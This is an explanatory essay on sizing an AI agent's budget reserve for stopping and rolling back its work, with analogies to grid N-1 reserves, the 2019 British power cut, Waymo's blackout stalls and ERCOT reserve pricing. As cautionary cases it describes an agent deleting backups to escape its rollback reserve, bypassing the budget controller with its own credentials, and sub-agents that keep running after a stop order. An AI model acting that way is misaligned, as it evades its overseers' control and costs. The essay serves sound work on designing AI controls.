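Time is the tighter limit, as the inventory suggested. At $40 an hour, the copying jobs cost at most $310 in 7.75 hours. The bill can approach $910 only if the agent also spends heavily on something else, such as calls to its model.

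These limits tighten as the agent works. Moving a 41st batch would raise R to $82 and V to 2.05 hours, which would lower the limits to $908 and 7.7 hours. The check before that batch must use the new values, because the agent will need the larger reserve as soon as it has moved the batch.

The extended rule holds during the rollback for much the same reason that the original holds during the shutdown. Each batch the agent restores adds $2 to the bill and takes $2 off R. It also moves the clock forward 3 minutes and takes 3 minutes off V. The sums stay the same as long as every restoration succeeds and uses no more money or time than planned.

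That condition matters because undoing an action is itself an action that can go wrong. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) treats compensation as such an action, with its own fees, time and calls. If a refund request times out, the agent doesn't know whether the customer received the money. It has to use more of its budget to find out, and repeating the request could pay the customer twice unless the payment service recognises duplicates. R and V should therefore include an allowance for checks and retries.

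R also covers only the part of the budget that a rollback uses, and the agent still needs the saved copies and permissions listed in the inventory. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists six ways to interrupt an agent and ranks rollback as the one that requires the most from the surrounding software.

The operator also has to decide when the agent can release the reserve for a batch. A sensible time is once the overseer has checked the batch and accepted it as final, since nobody then expects to undo it. If the agent could declare its own work final, it could release the reserve whenever the rest of its budget ran low.

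### The trap of irreversible actions

The extended rule has a serious flaw if the operator applies it naively, because it favours irreversible actions over reversible ones. R is the budget needed to undo what the agent has done, and an action that nobody can undo adds nothing to it.

Suppose the migration agent has moved 40 batches and reaches its limit of 7.75 hours. If it now deletes the saved copies of the old records, rollback becomes impossible, so R and V fall to zero and the limits return to $990 and 9.75 hours. The agent has gained 2 hours to finish the task. It doesn't need to intend any harm, since a system that searches for ways to finish within the rules may come across this one. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that an agent optimising within a contract will exploit the places where the contract and its purpose differ. The Airlock would not help, because it would enforce the flawed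 rule.

The operator can close this loophole by letting R and V fall only when the agent has restored a batch or the overseer has accepted it. Deleting a backup would then gain the agent no time. The agent could still avoid adding to R by choosing an irreversible method from the start, such as overwriting each old record instead of copying it. A ban on all irreversible actions would prevent that too and may suit the migration, but it would not work for a task that requires such an action, such as emailing customers about the change.

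Another remedy is to ask a person for approval. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), an experimental agent system, developers label each type of action as always irreversible (uploading a file), maybe irreversible (clicking a button) or never irreversible (scrolling a page). The system requests the user's approval for every "always" action and uses a language model to decide whether to request it for a "maybe" action.

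Approving requests uses up the overseer's attention. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) points out that people who receive too many requests begin to approve them reflexively. It recommends fixed rules that refuse clearly dangerous actions and allow clearly harmless ones, so that a person sees only the rest.

There is some evidence that intercepting irreversible actions works. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests agents that are falsely accused of error after doing a task correctly. Agents often accept the accusation and damage their work by "correcting" it. A gate on irreversible actions reduced this over-correction by about 72% across two AI models. Many agents still accepted the accusation, but the gate kept them from acting on it. This matters for rollback because an agent that undoes good work after a false report wastes its reserve.

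The operator can also set a budget for irreversible loss. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes charging each action for the loss that would remain after every available attempt at recovery. A trusted program sets the charge and reserves it before the action takes effect. If the total would exceed a set limit, the program refuses the action or refers it to a higher authority. The agent cannot influence the charge. If the program does not recognise an action, it uses the highest charge that could apply.

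Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the idea in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and their company would tolerate $250,000 of total unrecoverable exposure. A price alert prompted many of them to buy at once. With limits only on individual agents, the group exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. Under the irreversibility budget, each purchase counted as 52% of its value, an estimate of the most that would remain lost after recovery in all but the worst 5% of cases. With this budget, no run exceeded the tolerance.

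The result depends on correct charges, which the simulation supplied. When the charges were half the correct amount, 32% of runs exceeded the tolerance, and nothing in the ledger showed it. When they were four times too high, only 5% of the proposed spending went ahead, which an operator would soon notice. An operator who is unsure of the right charge should therefore set it high.

For the migration agent, this charge belongs in a separate account from the $1,000, because money held back for a rollback cannot restore a deleted record. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler allow for separate accounts when losses such as money and data have no common unit. The operator would then apply one limit to what the agent may need to spend on undoing its reversible actions and another to the permanent loss its irreversible actions may cause.

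### What the guarantee assumes

The rule protects the reserve only if its numbers are right, so the bill b has to include charges that have not arrived yet. In a separate payments example, Ciliberto and colleagues have the Airlock record the maximum amount of each payment before sending the instruction, and keep that entry even if the merchant charges later. A system that waited for receipts would miss money it had already committed. Docker's money cap has a similar problem when an agent uses a model with no listed price, because the total leaves out that part of the agent's spending.

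The charging rate r has to be the most the jobs could cost per hour, allowing for price rises and for jobs that add machines automatically. The allowance h has to cover the slowest shutdown. If the copying jobs took 30 minutes to close instead of 15, a shutdown starting at $990 would end at $1,010.

It is hard to establish a worst case by measurement. Bhardwaj and colleagues timed 31 turns by AI agents over two rounds. The typical turn took 48 seconds and three-quarters finished within 73 seconds, but the longest took 178 seconds in one round and 271 in the other. They based their working limit on the 73-second figure, because a limit long enough for the slowest turn would hardly ever stop anything. That makes sense for a spending cap, but a shutdown allowance chosen the same way would be too short about a quarter of the time. It is safer to design jobs that must finish within a fixed time,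 for example by having each one write only a few records before checking for a stop.

The agent must also be unable to bypass the Airlock. If the migration agent had its own password for the cloud service, it could double the copying jobs without the Airlock's approval. The jobs would then cost $80 an hour, and the $10 reserve would last for only 7.5 of the 15 minutes that the shutdown needs. Detecting the extra jobs later would not recover the money. Ciliberto and colleagues considered allowing in advance for everything an agent might do directly, but the Airlock would have to refuse every call if an agent could break the contract at any moment. They recommend isolating the agent instead. It would have no access to the Airlock's files or passwords, and its only network connection, if the contract allows one, would be to the company that runs its model.

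The controller must be running when the time comes to stop. If its machine freezes, the jobs keep incurring charges and nothing starts the shutdown. For such pauses, they suggest a lease, a permission that expires unless the Airlock keeps renewing it. The copying jobs could hold such a lease and shut themselves down when it expired. The operator would then have to reserve enough to cover the full length of the lease, because the jobs could keep incurring charges until it ran out.

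## Size the reserve for the worst single event

The extended budget rule reserves enough to undo everything the agent has done. That can be more than the operator needs when an agent divides its task among sub-agents, separate agents that it starts and directs. If a fault in one sub-agent's work would leave the others' work sound, the operator could reserve only enough to undo the part that would take the most budget to undo, and release the rest for work. Power grid operators have sized their reserves this way for decades, and their experience shows when the method fails.

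### The N-1 rule

Grid engineers call their version of this rule N-1, because a system with N components has to keep working after it loses any one of them. An operator finds the worst loss that one event can cause, called the largest single contingency, and holds at least that much in reserve. A grid with 40 power stations, the largest producing 900 megawatts (MW), would hold 900 MW. This reserve is enough if large losses happen one at a time and the operator can replace it before the next one.

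In North America, the *Disturbance Control Standard* makes the rule binding on the organisations that balance supply and demand in each area. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes such standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The version approved in 2018, BAL-002-3, has four steps. The time limits come from FERC's *Disturbance Control Standard* (2017), the order that approved the previous version.

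1. Find the largest single contingency. Each operator must have a process for this and review it every year. The process has to survey all contingencies, including single points of failure.
2. Hold a reserve at least as large as that contingency.
3. Recover within 15 minutes of a loss. The test is the gap between the power an area exchanges with its neighbours and the amount it had scheduled, with a correction for frequency. The operator must return this gap to zero, or to its earlier level if the area was already short of power.
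4. Rebuild the reserve within the following 90 minutes, which is 105 minutes after the loss. A further loss in that time restarts the clock.

The standard lifts the 15-minute deadline in two situations. One is a declared energy emergency in which the operator has already drawn its reserve below the largest contingency. The operator must then tell the regional coordinator and supply a recovery plan with a target time. The other is a set of losses within the same 105 minutes that together exceed the largest contingency.

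Other grids set the minimum differently. In western North America, the regional standard that took effect in 2021 requires a reserve equal to the largest single contingency or to 3% of load plus 3% of generation, whichever is greater. An area with 10,000 MW of load and 8,000 MW of generation would need 540 MW under the percentage test. If its largest power station produced 700 MW, it would have to hold 700 MW instead. The percentage test matters most in large areas with small power stations, where the largest single loss would be a poor measure of how much could fail.

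The countries of continental Europe share one grid, and a 2017 EU regulation sets a fixed "reference incident" of 3,000 MW for all of it. That roughly covers the loss of two of the continent's largest nuclear reactors at once. Britain's operator recalculates its own figure as conditions change. It was typically about 1,000 MW in 2019, according to ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), and rose to 1,260 MW when the Sizewell nuclear station was at full output.

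### Losses above the largest contingency

When FERC considered the earlier version of the standard, it was worried about the exemption for larger losses. A loss only slightly above the largest contingency would free an operator from the deadline, and the operator might then keep relying on its neighbours' power. FERC therefore asked whether operators should have some duty to recover from such losses.

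Grid companies and their associations opposed this. One group estimated that doubling reserves across North America to cover two large losses at once (N-2) could cost $150 million to $200 million a year. It also reported that losses had exceeded the largest contingency 95 times from 2012 to 2015, and that operators had recovered within 15 minutes in 91 of them. It added that rushing to bring in more generation after a severe transmission failure could interfere with work to relieve the damaged network.

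The 91 recoveries are good evidence that North American grids can usually absorb such losses. But the losses are fairly common, with 95 cases in four years, or about two a month. The grid operators presumably recovered because they had more than the minimum reserve or because neighbouring areas made up the difference. An agent working from a single budget has no such backup unless its operator arranges for somebody to supply extra money or staff.

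In January 2017 FERC left the exemption in place. It ordered NERC to study the risk from losses above the largest contingency and to report two years after the standard took effect.

The same companies cited a calculation that four large generators in the eastern grid would trip at random within two hours only once in 350 years. They excluded catastrophic transmission failures, but by their own account double losses typically come from severe transmission events, such as bad weather, major equipment faults and protection system failures. Each of these can disconnect several generators together, which a calculation about random trips doesn't cover.

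Bell (2026) explains in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* that the chance of two independent failures happening together is the product of their separate chances, which is usually tiny. If the failures share a cause, or if one triggers the other, the chance of both is higher, perhaps much higher. One short circuit can disconnect several generators that should have withstood it, and one price signal can switch on thousands of electric car chargers together. Bell notes that the British events of the last 20 years in which automatic equipment cut off customers involved linked failures.

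Britain's current grid operator, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), nevertheless recommended in 2025 against taking extra measures to cover all simultaneous losses. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* treats this as a question of value for consumers. Bell points out that simultaneous losses are too rare for anyone to estimate their probability with confidence. NESO based its estimates on six years of data, counting cases in which two or more units tripped within 10 minutes.

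### The British power cut of 9 August 2019

The best-documented of these British events began at 4:52 on a Friday afternoon, when lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Such strikes are routine, and the line's protection cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second. The operator was holding 1,000 MW of reserve. ESO, the company that then ran the grid, gives these figures for what followed:

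| Time after the strike | What stopped supplying power | Loss (MW) | Running total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 second | Small generators whose protection reacted to the electrical disturbance | 150 | 150 |
| About 1 second | Most of the Hornsea offshore wind farm | 737 | 887 |
| About 1 second | The steam turbine at Little Barford power station | 244 | 1,131 |
| Almost immediately | More small generators, whose protection reacted to the rapid fall in frequency | 350 | 1,481 |
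| About 1 minute | A gas turbine at Little Barford | 210 | 1,691 |
| About 1.5 minutes | The other gas turbine at Little Barford | 187 | 1,878 |

The reserve stopped the fall in frequency after 25 seconds, and the frequency began to recover. But the operator had used all of its reserve by the time the first gas turbine tripped. The frequency fell again, and automatic equipment disconnected customers before plant staff shut down the other gas turbine by hand.

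The *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) by Ofgem, the British energy regulator, gives a higher total loss of at least 1,990 MW because it includes other small generators that probably dropped out as the frequency fell. Equipment disconnected 1.15 million customers, which cut demand by 892 MW. The frequency was back to normal within 5 minutes, and everyone had power again within 45 minutes. Some trains had shut themselves down, and passengers had to get off 30 trains that were stranded on the line.

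The two large power stations should have withstood the lightning strike, and the operator had no duty to plan for losing both. Reserve providers also delivered less than they had promised, but Ofgem did not think full delivery would have prevented the power cut.

The sizing calculation also contained an error that did not depend on where the lightning struck. The largest risk on the operator's list was a group of three generators near Saltend, in Yorkshire, which together supplied 969 MW. The operator correctly treated them as one risk, since a fault on both circuits of a double-circuit line would disconnect all three. But the same fault would also have made small local generators trip, and the resulting fall in frequency would have disconnected more. Ofgem calculated that the total loss would have been at least 1,600 MW, well above the 1,000 MW in reserve.

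The operator knew that small generators could trip in this way, but it counted them only when it saw a heightened risk, such as bad weather, or judged the extra reserve worth the money. Ofgem did not find that any breach by the operator had contributed to the power cut, though it was still examining how the operator applied the standard. An operator can therefore follow an N-1 rule and still hold too little reserve if it stops tracing an event's consequences too early.

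The event also reduced the reserve, because the automatic equipment disconnected local networks that contained some of the generators supplying reserve power. A reserve needs to be where the event it covers cannot disable it.

### Driverless cars in the San Francisco blackout

People's attention can run out in much the same way. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo, a driverless taxi service, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

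A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks early in its deployment and that they worked in smaller outages. During a larger blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation.

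Waymo (2026) told the California regulator in a filing that the first signals went dark around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above the usual number and replies slowed. Some cars stood waiting at junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., the company suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park cars or call them back to the depot.

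It recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area that day. After more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself. The count includes stops for ordinary traffic and other causes, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals.

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and that one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The company's hotline for emergency services was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and in at least one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes for an answer. A car stopped in a junction is not in a safe state, so the need for human attention was greatest when the least was available.

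Average demand is a poor guide to the size of the reserve. Suppose 120 cars each need one minute of a remote worker's time in an hour. If the requests arrive evenly, two workers can handle them with little delay. If all 120 arrive at once, the two workers need a full hour to handle them, and the last car waits nearly that long. These numbers are invented, and the company has not published the real ones. According to SFCTA, the company's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars at a public hearing in March 2026.

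The blackout also affected the places where the cars could wait safely. Waymo had begun recalling cars at about 3 p.m. because its facilities were losing power. On the streets, some robotaxis blocked others. Stanford CIS, a university centre for internet law, observes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company handles each car separately.

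Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out and tell the whole fleet, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Staff also get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. One person's decision can then replace hundreds of separate confirmations, if someone recognises that the requests have the same cause.

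### Add up an agent's rollback bills by cause

The British operator and Waymo each faced a common-cause event, in which one cause makes several demands on the reserve at once. Agents can face such events too. The method that follows is an inference from these cases, not an established practice.

Suppose the agent in the invented example splits the migration among four sub-agents, which together run the same copying jobs at $40 an hour. Undoing a batch still costs $2 and takes 3 minutes.

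| Subtask | Batches moved | Cost of rollback | Time for rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact details | 40 | $80 | 2 hours |
| Order histories | 25 | $50 | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Payment records | 15 | $30 | 45 minutes |
| Support notes | 10 | $20 | 30 minutes |
| All four | 90 | $180 | 4 hours 30 minutes, one after another |

If the subtasks can only fail separately, the largest single contingency is the $80 for contact details. But if all four sub-agents use one credential, anyone who steals it could alter every record they have moved, so the largest single contingency is $180.

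The operator lists the things that could go wrong and, for each one, adds up the resources needed to roll back every subtask it could spoil. The operator then keeps the largest total in reserve.

| Cause | Subtasks it could spoil | Rollback bill |
|---|---|---|
| An error in one sub-agent's own script | At worst, contact details | $80 |
| A faulty date converter | Order histories, payment records and support notes | $100 |
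| A stolen credential shared by all four | All of them | $180 |

The faulty converter costs more to deal with than a failure of the largest subtask, even though the converter doesn't affect that subtask. An operator who considered only the largest subtask would miss it.

A shared cause can make it much more likely that several subtasks will need a rollback at once. Suppose each of four subtasks has a 5% chance of needing one. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four will need a rollback is 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million. If there is also a 1% chance that somebody steals the credential they share and alters everything, that chance rises to at least 1%, which is 1,600 times as high.

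Raising the reserve from $80 to $180 lowers the highest permitted bill from $910 to $810, after allowing $10 for the stop. The effect on time depends on whether the rollbacks can run together. If the old database can accept all four at once, they take 2 hours and the agent may still work for 7.75 hours. If they have to run one after another, they take 4.5 hours and the agent must stop working after 5.25 hours. Even if the rollbacks can run together, the engineer may have to check the results one at a time.

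The operator can make the worst single event smaller instead of enlarging the reserve. If each sub-agent has its own credential, limited to its own records, the worst case falls to $100. With separate date converters as well, it falls to $80. Grid operators do something similar when they reduce the output of a large power station so that losing it would matter less, as Britain's operator had done with the Saltend group on the day of the power cut.

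Some shared causes are harder to remove. If all four sub-agents run on the same AI model and one misreads an instruction, the others are likely to misread it too. The fault that corrupted accented names could spread this way, because several sub-agents might write the same incorrect code. Giving them different credentials would not help, nor would having another sub-agent check the work with the same model.

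A common-cause event can also disable the rollback itself, as the British disconnections disabled some of the grid's reserve. If the rollback depends on the stolen credential, the agent can't write to the old database after the overseer revokes that credential. The operator needs the separate credential for restoring records, and should store it where a thief with the working credential can't reach it.

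An order from the overseer can also be a common cause. Suppose the company decides not to buy the new database. Nothing has failed, but the overseer now wants all 90 batches rolled back, which costs $180. An operator who holds $80 has planned for a fault in one subtask but not for the whole task being cancelled, and should tell the overseer this before work begins.

If the operator can't hold back $180, it can at least decide beforehand what to do when the reserve is too small. Britain's grid does this with automatic disconnection, which cuts off more demand in each of eight stages as the frequency falls, so that only some customers lose power. The migration's operator might block edits to the moved records, restore the contact details first and leave the support notes until more money arrives.

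### Sub-agents that outlive the agent that started them

A stop order has to reach every sub-agent as well as the agent that started them. In many operating systems, ending a program does not automatically end the programs it started. Another process adopts these "orphans", and they keep running. A sub-agent with its own process, credential and connection to a model can likewise keep running after the overseer ends the main agent, with nothing left to read its results or tell it to stop. OpenClaw's instructions to ask the agent to end its background processes would not help here, because that agent is no longer running.

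An orphaned sub-agent uses up the reserve by running up charges and by adding work to the rollback. Suppose each of the four sub-agents spends $10 an hour on copying jobs, and one survives the stop and runs unnoticed for 6 hours. It adds $60 to the bill, six times what the operator reserved for the stop. Each batch it moves after the stop adds $2 and 3 minutes to the rollback. If the rollback has already begun, the orphan may move the restored batches again, so the operator must confirm that every sub-agent has ended before restoring anything.

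The operator needs a register of sub-agents that doesn't depend on the main agent. The program that enforces the budget is a good place to keep it. Each time an agent asks to start a sub-agent, the program can record the sub-agent's process, credential and maximum cost per hour, and refuse the request if the reserve couldn't cover stopping one more. Sub-agents should have to make the same request before starting their own sub-agents.

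Leases stop sub-agents that a stop message fails to reach. If each sub-agent holds a 15-minute lease that only the budget program can renew, an orphaned sub-agent will begin to close down within 15 minutes of its last renewal. Closing down takes another 15 minutes. In the worst case, the stop message reaches none of the four sub-agents, which together cost $40 an hour and run for another half hour. The operator must therefore reserve $20 for the stop instead of $10.

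This partly conflicts with the advice to separate credentials. A shared credential can make all the sub-agents fail together, but revoking it also cuts them all off at once. With four credentials, an overseer in a hurry may miss one. The operator can keep both benefits by giving each sub-agent its own short-lived credential and issuing them all from one place, where one command stops all renewals.

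This works only if one organisation controls all the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes that case from shared systems, in which several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules and none can act alone on the whole system. If the migration agent had hired another company's agent to clean up addresses, the migration agent's operator could withdraw the hired agent's access and refuse further payment but could not shut it down. The contract between the companies would have to specify who stops it, how quickly, and who pays for undoing its work. Reid and colleagues also list as a concern oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene", which is close to what happened to Waymo's remote staff.

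### Rebuild the reserve before taking new risks

An N-1 reserve covers one event, so once the operator uses it, the system is exposed until the operator replaces it. FERC describes a grid that has not recovered from a loss as weakened, so that a second contingency could lead to cascading failures. The 90-minute limit on rebuilding the reserve keeps this period short.

For an agent, the equivalent is a hold on risky work. Until its reserve is restored, the agent takes no irreversible action and no action that could increase the resources a rollback would need. A grid operator cannot impose such a hold because customers need electricity while it rebuilds its reserve, but an agent can usually postpone work such as a database migration. A time limit alone would work badly for the agent because it could spend the whole 90 minutes making changes it could not undo.

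Suppose the four subtasks can fail only separately, so the operator reserves $80 for a rollback and $10 for the stop. The agent has spent $870 when the overseer orders a rollback of the contact details. Stopping the jobs costs $10 and the rollback costs $80, which brings spending to $960 and leaves $40 of the $1,000 budget. The most expensive remaining subtask to roll back is the order histories, at $50. To restart the jobs, the agent would need to reserve that $50 plus $10 to stop them again, which would bring the total to $1,020 and exceed the budget.

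The agent therefore has to wait while the overseer decides what to do. If the overseer checks the order histories and accepts them as final, the largest remaining rollback costs $30 and the total falls to exactly $1,000. That satisfies the rule but leaves nothing to spend on work. To move the contact details again, the agent needs $80 in reserve for another rollback, so the overseer must add at least $50 plus the cost of the work. Investigating the fault also costs money if the agent has to call its model, so the operator may want to set aside a small sum for that.

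For other resources, the operator can free storage by deleting the saved copies of accepted batches, renew a credential, or bring in a second engineer when the first is tired. Lost time is not recoverable, so if the rollback has used up the hours reserved for it, the overseer has to extend the deadline or drop part of the task.

A second failure during the hold is more suspicious than the first. The companies that responded to FERC argued that repeated losses within the rebuilding period were rare. FERC accepted that each loss could restart that period, but told NERC to collect data on how often this happened. An agent's operator will seldom have enough history to conclude that a second failure is a coincidence, so it is safer to treat two rollbacks in quick succession as a sign of a shared cause, keep all the sub-agents stopped until someone has looked for that cause, and keep enough in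 reserve to undo everything it could have affected.

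## Weigh the size against the cost of falling short

An operator who sizes a reserve for the worst single event doesn't account for how likely that event is. An operator who holds $180 in case somebody steals a shared credential holds the same amount whether such thefts happen monthly or once a century. The operator could instead keep adding to the reserve until the next dollar would cost more to hold than it would save, on average, by reducing shortfalls.

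### The rule for the best size

The rule needs two prices. The first, c, is the cost of holding one more dollar in reserve during a run, mainly the work that the dollar would otherwise have paid for. The second, v, is the loss from each dollar by which the reserve falls short when an order comes. Let N be the amount that an order needs, which is zero in a run without one, and let R be the reserve. In the budget rule R was the full cost of a rollback, but here it is the amount the operator decides to hold, which may be less. The average cost per run is then

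cR + v × (average shortfall)

where the shortfall is N − R if the need exceeds the reserve, and zero otherwise.

Adding a dollar to the reserve always costs c. It saves v only in runs where the need exceeds R, because in the other runs the reserve was already large enough. If P(N > R) is the probability that the need exceeds the reserve, the average saving is v × P(N > R). This probability falls as the reserve grows, so the operator should keep adding until the saving has fallen to the cost:

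P(N > R) = c/v

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who decides each morning how many newspapers to buy. When the need can take only certain values, there may be no reserve that satisfies the equation exactly, so the operator holds the smallest reserve at which P(N > R) is no more than c/v.

Suppose that in the invented migration, 90% of runs end without a rollback order. In 7%, the overseer wants only the contact details undone, which costs $80. In 2%, the overseer wants the order histories undone too, which brings the total to $130. In 1%, all four subtasks have to be undone, for a total of $180. These figures exclude the $10 for the stop. Each dollar held in reserve costs 5 cents.

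| Reserve | Chance that the need exceeds it | Average shortfall | Total cost if v is $1 | Total cost if v is $2.50 | Total cost if v is $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10.00 | $10.00 | $25.00 | $200.00 |
| $80 | 3% | $2.00 | $6.00 | $9.00 | $44.00 |
| $130 | 1% | $0.50 | $7.00 | $7.75 | $16.50 |
| $180 | 0% | $0 | $9.00 | $9.00 | $9.00 |

With v at $1, c/v is 5%. The chance of needing more than $80 is 3%, so the operator stops at $80. With v at $2.50, c/v is 2%, which is below that 3%, so the operator goes on to $130. With v at $20, c/v is 0.25%, which is below even the 1% chance of a complete rollback, so the operator holds $180. Each choice has the lowest total cost in its column of the table.

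A loss of $20 for each missing dollar is plausible. Restoring a batch costs $2, so every missing $2 leaves one batch of customers with corrupted records, and setting v at $20 means counting that damage as $40 a batch. Much of the damage falls on the customers, so an operator who counts only its own losses will set v too low and hold too little in reserve.

### How electricity markets put a price on reserve

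Electricity markets have their own names for these quantities. The value of lost load is what it costs customers to go without one megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity. The loss-of-load probability is the chance that the grid operator will soon have to cut some customers off. Multiplying the two gives the value of one more megawatt of reserve for an hour. This is the same rule in the form c = v × P(N > R). The grid operator calculates this value at every reserve size, rather than finding one best size, and buys more reserve as long as the next megawatt costs less than it is worth. Plotting the values gives a downward-sloping line called the operating reserve demand curve.

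The economist William Hogan proposed deriving the curve in this way. His 2013 paper, *Electricity Scarcity Pricing Through Operating Reserves*, argues that when prices stay too low during shortages, companies have too little reason to build power stations and customers have too little reason to use less. King's *Evolution and Value of the ERCOT Operating Reserve Demand Curve* shows that prices stayed too low in Texas on 2 February 2011, when they reached the legal cap for only part of the time that the grid operator was cutting off customers. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, introduced a curve in 2014.

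ERCOT estimated the probability from the differences between the reserve it had forecast an hour ahead and the reserve it actually had, using data going back to December 2010 (ERCOT, 2024). It fitted a normal distribution (a bell curve) to these errors, then shifted the curve to the right by a minimum level of reserve. Below that minimum, the price was the full value of lost load.

The figures below assume a value of lost load of $5,000 per MWh and a minimum of 3,000 MW, both of which Texas has used. The forecast error is invented, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1,000 MW.

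| Reserve | Chance of falling below the minimum | Value of one more megawatt for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3,000 MW | Treated as certain | $5,000 |
| 4,000 MW | 15.9% | $793 |
| 5,000 MW | 2.3% | $114 |
| 6,000 MW | 0.13% | $7 |

A power station that would make $60 profit by selling another megawatt-hour is therefore worth more in reserve when the grid has 5,000 MW spare, but worth more generating power when the grid has 6,000 MW spare.

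Officials have adjusted the curve as well as calculated it. In March 2019 and again in March 2020, they chose to raise the average forecast error in the formula by a quarter of a standard deviation, without new data prompting the change. In the invented example, the two changes together would nearly triple the value at 5,000 MW, from $114 to $334. Larger changes followed the winter storm of February 2021, when Texas had long blackouts.

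| Period | Value of lost load in the curve, per MWh | Minimum reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Before the February 2021 storm | $9,000 | 2,000 MW |
| After the storm, until the end of 2021 | $2,000 | 2,000 MW |
| From January 2022 | $5,000 | 3,000 MW |

The higher minimum reserve can matter more than the lower value of lost load, which had nearly halved by 2022. With the invented forecast error, adding a megawatt to 5,000 MW of reserve would have been worth about $12 under the rules before the storm and $114 under the 2022 rules.

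Since December 2025, Texas has used a separate curve for each of several kinds of reserve, and every few minutes its market software divides capacity between producing power and waiting in reserve. The original plan assigned the most valuable part of the old curve to the fastest reserve and what was left to the slowest. The state's independent market monitor objected that the software could not trade one kind against another efficiently and that the slowest kind would be priced too low in a shortage. ERCOT's *RTC* (2025) records the change to blended curves, which give every kind a share of the minimum.

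ERCOT's *Day-Ahead Operations* (2026), which gives the market rules as of July 2026, values the first 3,000 MW of reserves at between $5,000 for the slowest and $9,052 for the fastest. Further reserves are valued less. If prices stay at the $5,000 cap for 12 hours out of 24, the value of lost load drops to $2,000 until at least a day later. A blackout is no less harmful after 12 hours of high prices, so the lower figure is better understood as a limit on electricity bills than as an estimate of the loss.

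### Sizing by risk on a model grid

An operator can also use probabilities without putting a price on the loss. Mieth, Dvorkin and Ortega-Vazquez (2021), in *Risk-Aware Dimensioning and Procurement of Contingency Reserve*, set a target for the "expected energy not served". For each contingency, they multiply the electricity that customers would go without by the probability of the event, and then add up the results. Their method works in rounds:

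1. Software draws up the cheapest schedule of power stations for the day under the usual reserve rules.
2. It simulates each contingency on a list and finds how much demand the remaining stations and lines could not serve.
3. It calculates the expected energy not served and stops if the total is below the target.
4. Otherwise, it notes which reserves each contingency called on. It then draws up a new schedule that leaves room on the power lines for those reserves to get through, and returns to the second step.

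The software can protect against every contingency on the list or concentrate on the worst. To find the worst, it ranks contingencies by expected energy not served and selects them, starting with the highest, until their probabilities add up to a chosen level, which was 10% in the tests. It then leaves enough room on the lines for the probability-weighted average of those cases.

Mieth and colleagues tried six variants on a standard model of a grid with 73 connection points and 120 lines, over one simulated day. All six cut the expected energy not served almost to zero within nine rounds. The cost of running the grid, initially $3.72 million, rose by only 0.01% to 0.03%, or roughly $400 to $1,100. The total reserve changed by only −0.6% to +0.5%. The software mostly moved reserve from a few large sites to many smaller ones. The first schedule had about enough reserve, but the lines could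 not deliver some of it from where it was located.

The near-zero risk applies only to the contingencies on the list. Two of the variants included severe weather, but the formula leaves out other common causes of failure. The finding about location is more robust and probably carries over to agents, though this is an inference. Before adding to the $180, the migration's operator should check that the money can be used for the bills it has to cover, since credit with a cloud provider can't be used to refund a customer.

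### Rare orders leave little data

ERCOT can compare forecast and actual reserves every hour of the year, but an agent's operator may have only a few dozen similar runs to learn from. Most of those runs will have ended without a rollback order.

If a complete rollback is necessary in 1% of runs, an operator with 100 past runs has a 37% chance of never having seen one. An operator who then estimated the probability as zero would hold at most $130, even with v at $20. A record of 100 runs without a complete rollback is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.25%, the operator would need about 1,200 such runs. The operator therefore needs the most data when c/v is low, which is when a shortfall would do the most harm.

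Having plenty of data does not settle the matter either. ERCOT's *SAWG ORDC Discussion Analysis and Positions* (2016) quotes a memo about certain hours in the summer of 2015 when the Texas curve implied a loss-of-load probability of "well under 1%" while ERCOT was considering asking the public to use less electricity. Either the curve understated the danger or the operators were too cautious, and it is hard to tell which because loss of load is rare.

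The model can also contain plain mistakes. In September 2025, *ERCOT Staff Response to IMM 2024 State of the Market Report* (Collins, 2025) announced that ERCOT was proposing to size two of its reserves by a probabilistic method, as the market monitor had recommended. The following July, ERCOT's *Discrepancy from 2026 Ancillary Services Methodology* (2026) disclosed that errors in processing the forecast data had made the model understate uncertainty. The correct requirement for the two reserves together would have been about 3,700 MW higher in an average hour. ERCOT had experienced no reliability problems as a result, but that is weak evidence about events that a grid may not face for years.

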